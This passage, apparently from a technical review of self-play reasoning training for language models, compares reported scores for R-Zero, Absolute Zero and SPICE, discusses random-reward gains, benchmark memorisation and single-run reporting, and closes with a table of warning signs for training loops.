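The two groups' R-Zero runs at 4B average 46.6 and 48.2 on the same nine tests. This 1.6-point difference between two runs of the same method is larger than the gap between R-Zero and Absolute Zero in either paper. More than half of it comes from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, where R-Zero scored 27.8 in one paper and 36.4 in the other.

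Some of the *SPICE* figures also need checking, because the table may contain copying errors. Of SPICE's 44 scores across four models, 20 exactly equal another row's score for the same model and test. Some matches are likely on small tests, but at 8B both AIME scores, each averaged over 32 attempts, are identical to Absolute Zero's.

Curves over many iterations would be more useful than final scores, but few exist for both kinds of loop. In their survey, Yu, Mou and colleagues plot scores for a method that trains a model on its own pseudo-labels, without a proposer. By the third iteration, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and a 7-billion-parameter one from 45.3 to 50.6. Both then gained little or declined. The survey reports no grounded run for comparison. Liu, Yu and colleagues write in *SPADE* that PasoDoble, a 2025 system whose proposer draws on an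 outside knowledge base, kept improving past R-Zero's plateau.

### What else could explain the differences

*SPICE* trains Absolute Zero and SPICE for 640 iterations but stops R-Zero at five, because R-Zero's scores fell after that, and reports R-Zero's best score. The iteration counts are not comparable, since each R-Zero iteration contains many updates. The systems also used three different training algorithms and made one, five or eight training attempts per task. Short runs cannot show where improvement ends, and even J-Zero's curve was still rising at its tenth and last iteration.

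Absolute Zero trains only on code, but none of the tests in either table involves programming, so its results depend on how well that training transfers to other subjects. Pu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by changing the source of the reward while keeping the same kind of task.

**Single runs.** Neither table gives a spread over repeated training runs.

The two tables cover models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Liu, Belli and colleagues compared voting with reached states in a 30-billion-parameter model, but these results do not show how models with many more parameters would behave.

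**Accuracy can rise without correct rewards.** In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards and 27.1 for majority voting, so most of the gain from voting may not have come from the votes. They attribute the random-reward gain to the clipping in GRPO, which can strengthen habits the model already has. Here, the share of answers that reasoned in code, without running it, rose from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing.

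Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. Gupta and Joshi cite a result that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. They add that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same sign of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, which belongs to the family used in R-Few's table. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), an unsuitable prompt format probably made the untrained Qwen model look worse than it was, so part of any gain is recovery from the effect of that format.

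Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data did not overlap with the data used to train Qwen2.5-Math. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model too, though on only two kinds of task.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw gains on newly generated arithmetic problems from training OLMo 2 with random rewards. They trained one version of the model 16 times on the same set of responses. It started at 13.5% accuracy and the best run ended at 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so reporting the best run alone would greatly overstate the benefit of random rewards. This version had just begun mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected, task-focused data. A version from just before that stage gained 0.6 points on average from the same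 responses and rewards.

Using a different model family therefore only partly guards against gains that random rewards would also produce. *SPICE*'s OctoThinker models are based on Llama, but they too went through mid-training, so they might also improve under random rewards. If two methods benefit equally from this, the difference between them is still meaningful, but their gains over the base model are not. A convincing test would rerun the loop several times with random rewards and compare the averages on problems written after the base model's training data was collected.

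### Warning signs

| What appears | Likely cause | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises but held-out accuracy does not | Overtraining, or a checker that accepts more wrong answers | Regrade recent answers with an outside checker |
| Agreement approaches 100% | The solver gives one answer whatever the question | Read its answers to unrelated questions |
| Reward drops at regular intervals | A new batch of tasks has arrived | Accuracy on a fixed set of tasks |
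| More tasks have a suitable difficulty, but the solver cracks no new hard problems | Padded, ambiguous or unlearnable tasks | Read a random sample of tasks |
| Questions get longer and their wording more varied | Old skills in new words | Compare solution methods across all rounds |
| Solve rates cluster at 0 and 1 | The solver's answers have stopped varying | Entropy, and the number of different solutions per task |
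| Few new tasks enter the pool | The proposer repeats itself, or its tasks are too easy or too hard | Why the filter rejects tasks |
| The overall average holds steady while the practised skill declines | Other tests hide a collapse | Plot the practised skill separately |
| Pass@1 rises and pass@64 falls | Sharper use of old ability, with some losses | List the hard problems gained and lost |
| The paper gives one score per method | Selection of the best checkpoint or run | The full curve, and the spread over repeated runs |
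| Gains appear only on Qwen models and older tests | Memorised problems, or better formatting | A random-reward control on newer problems |
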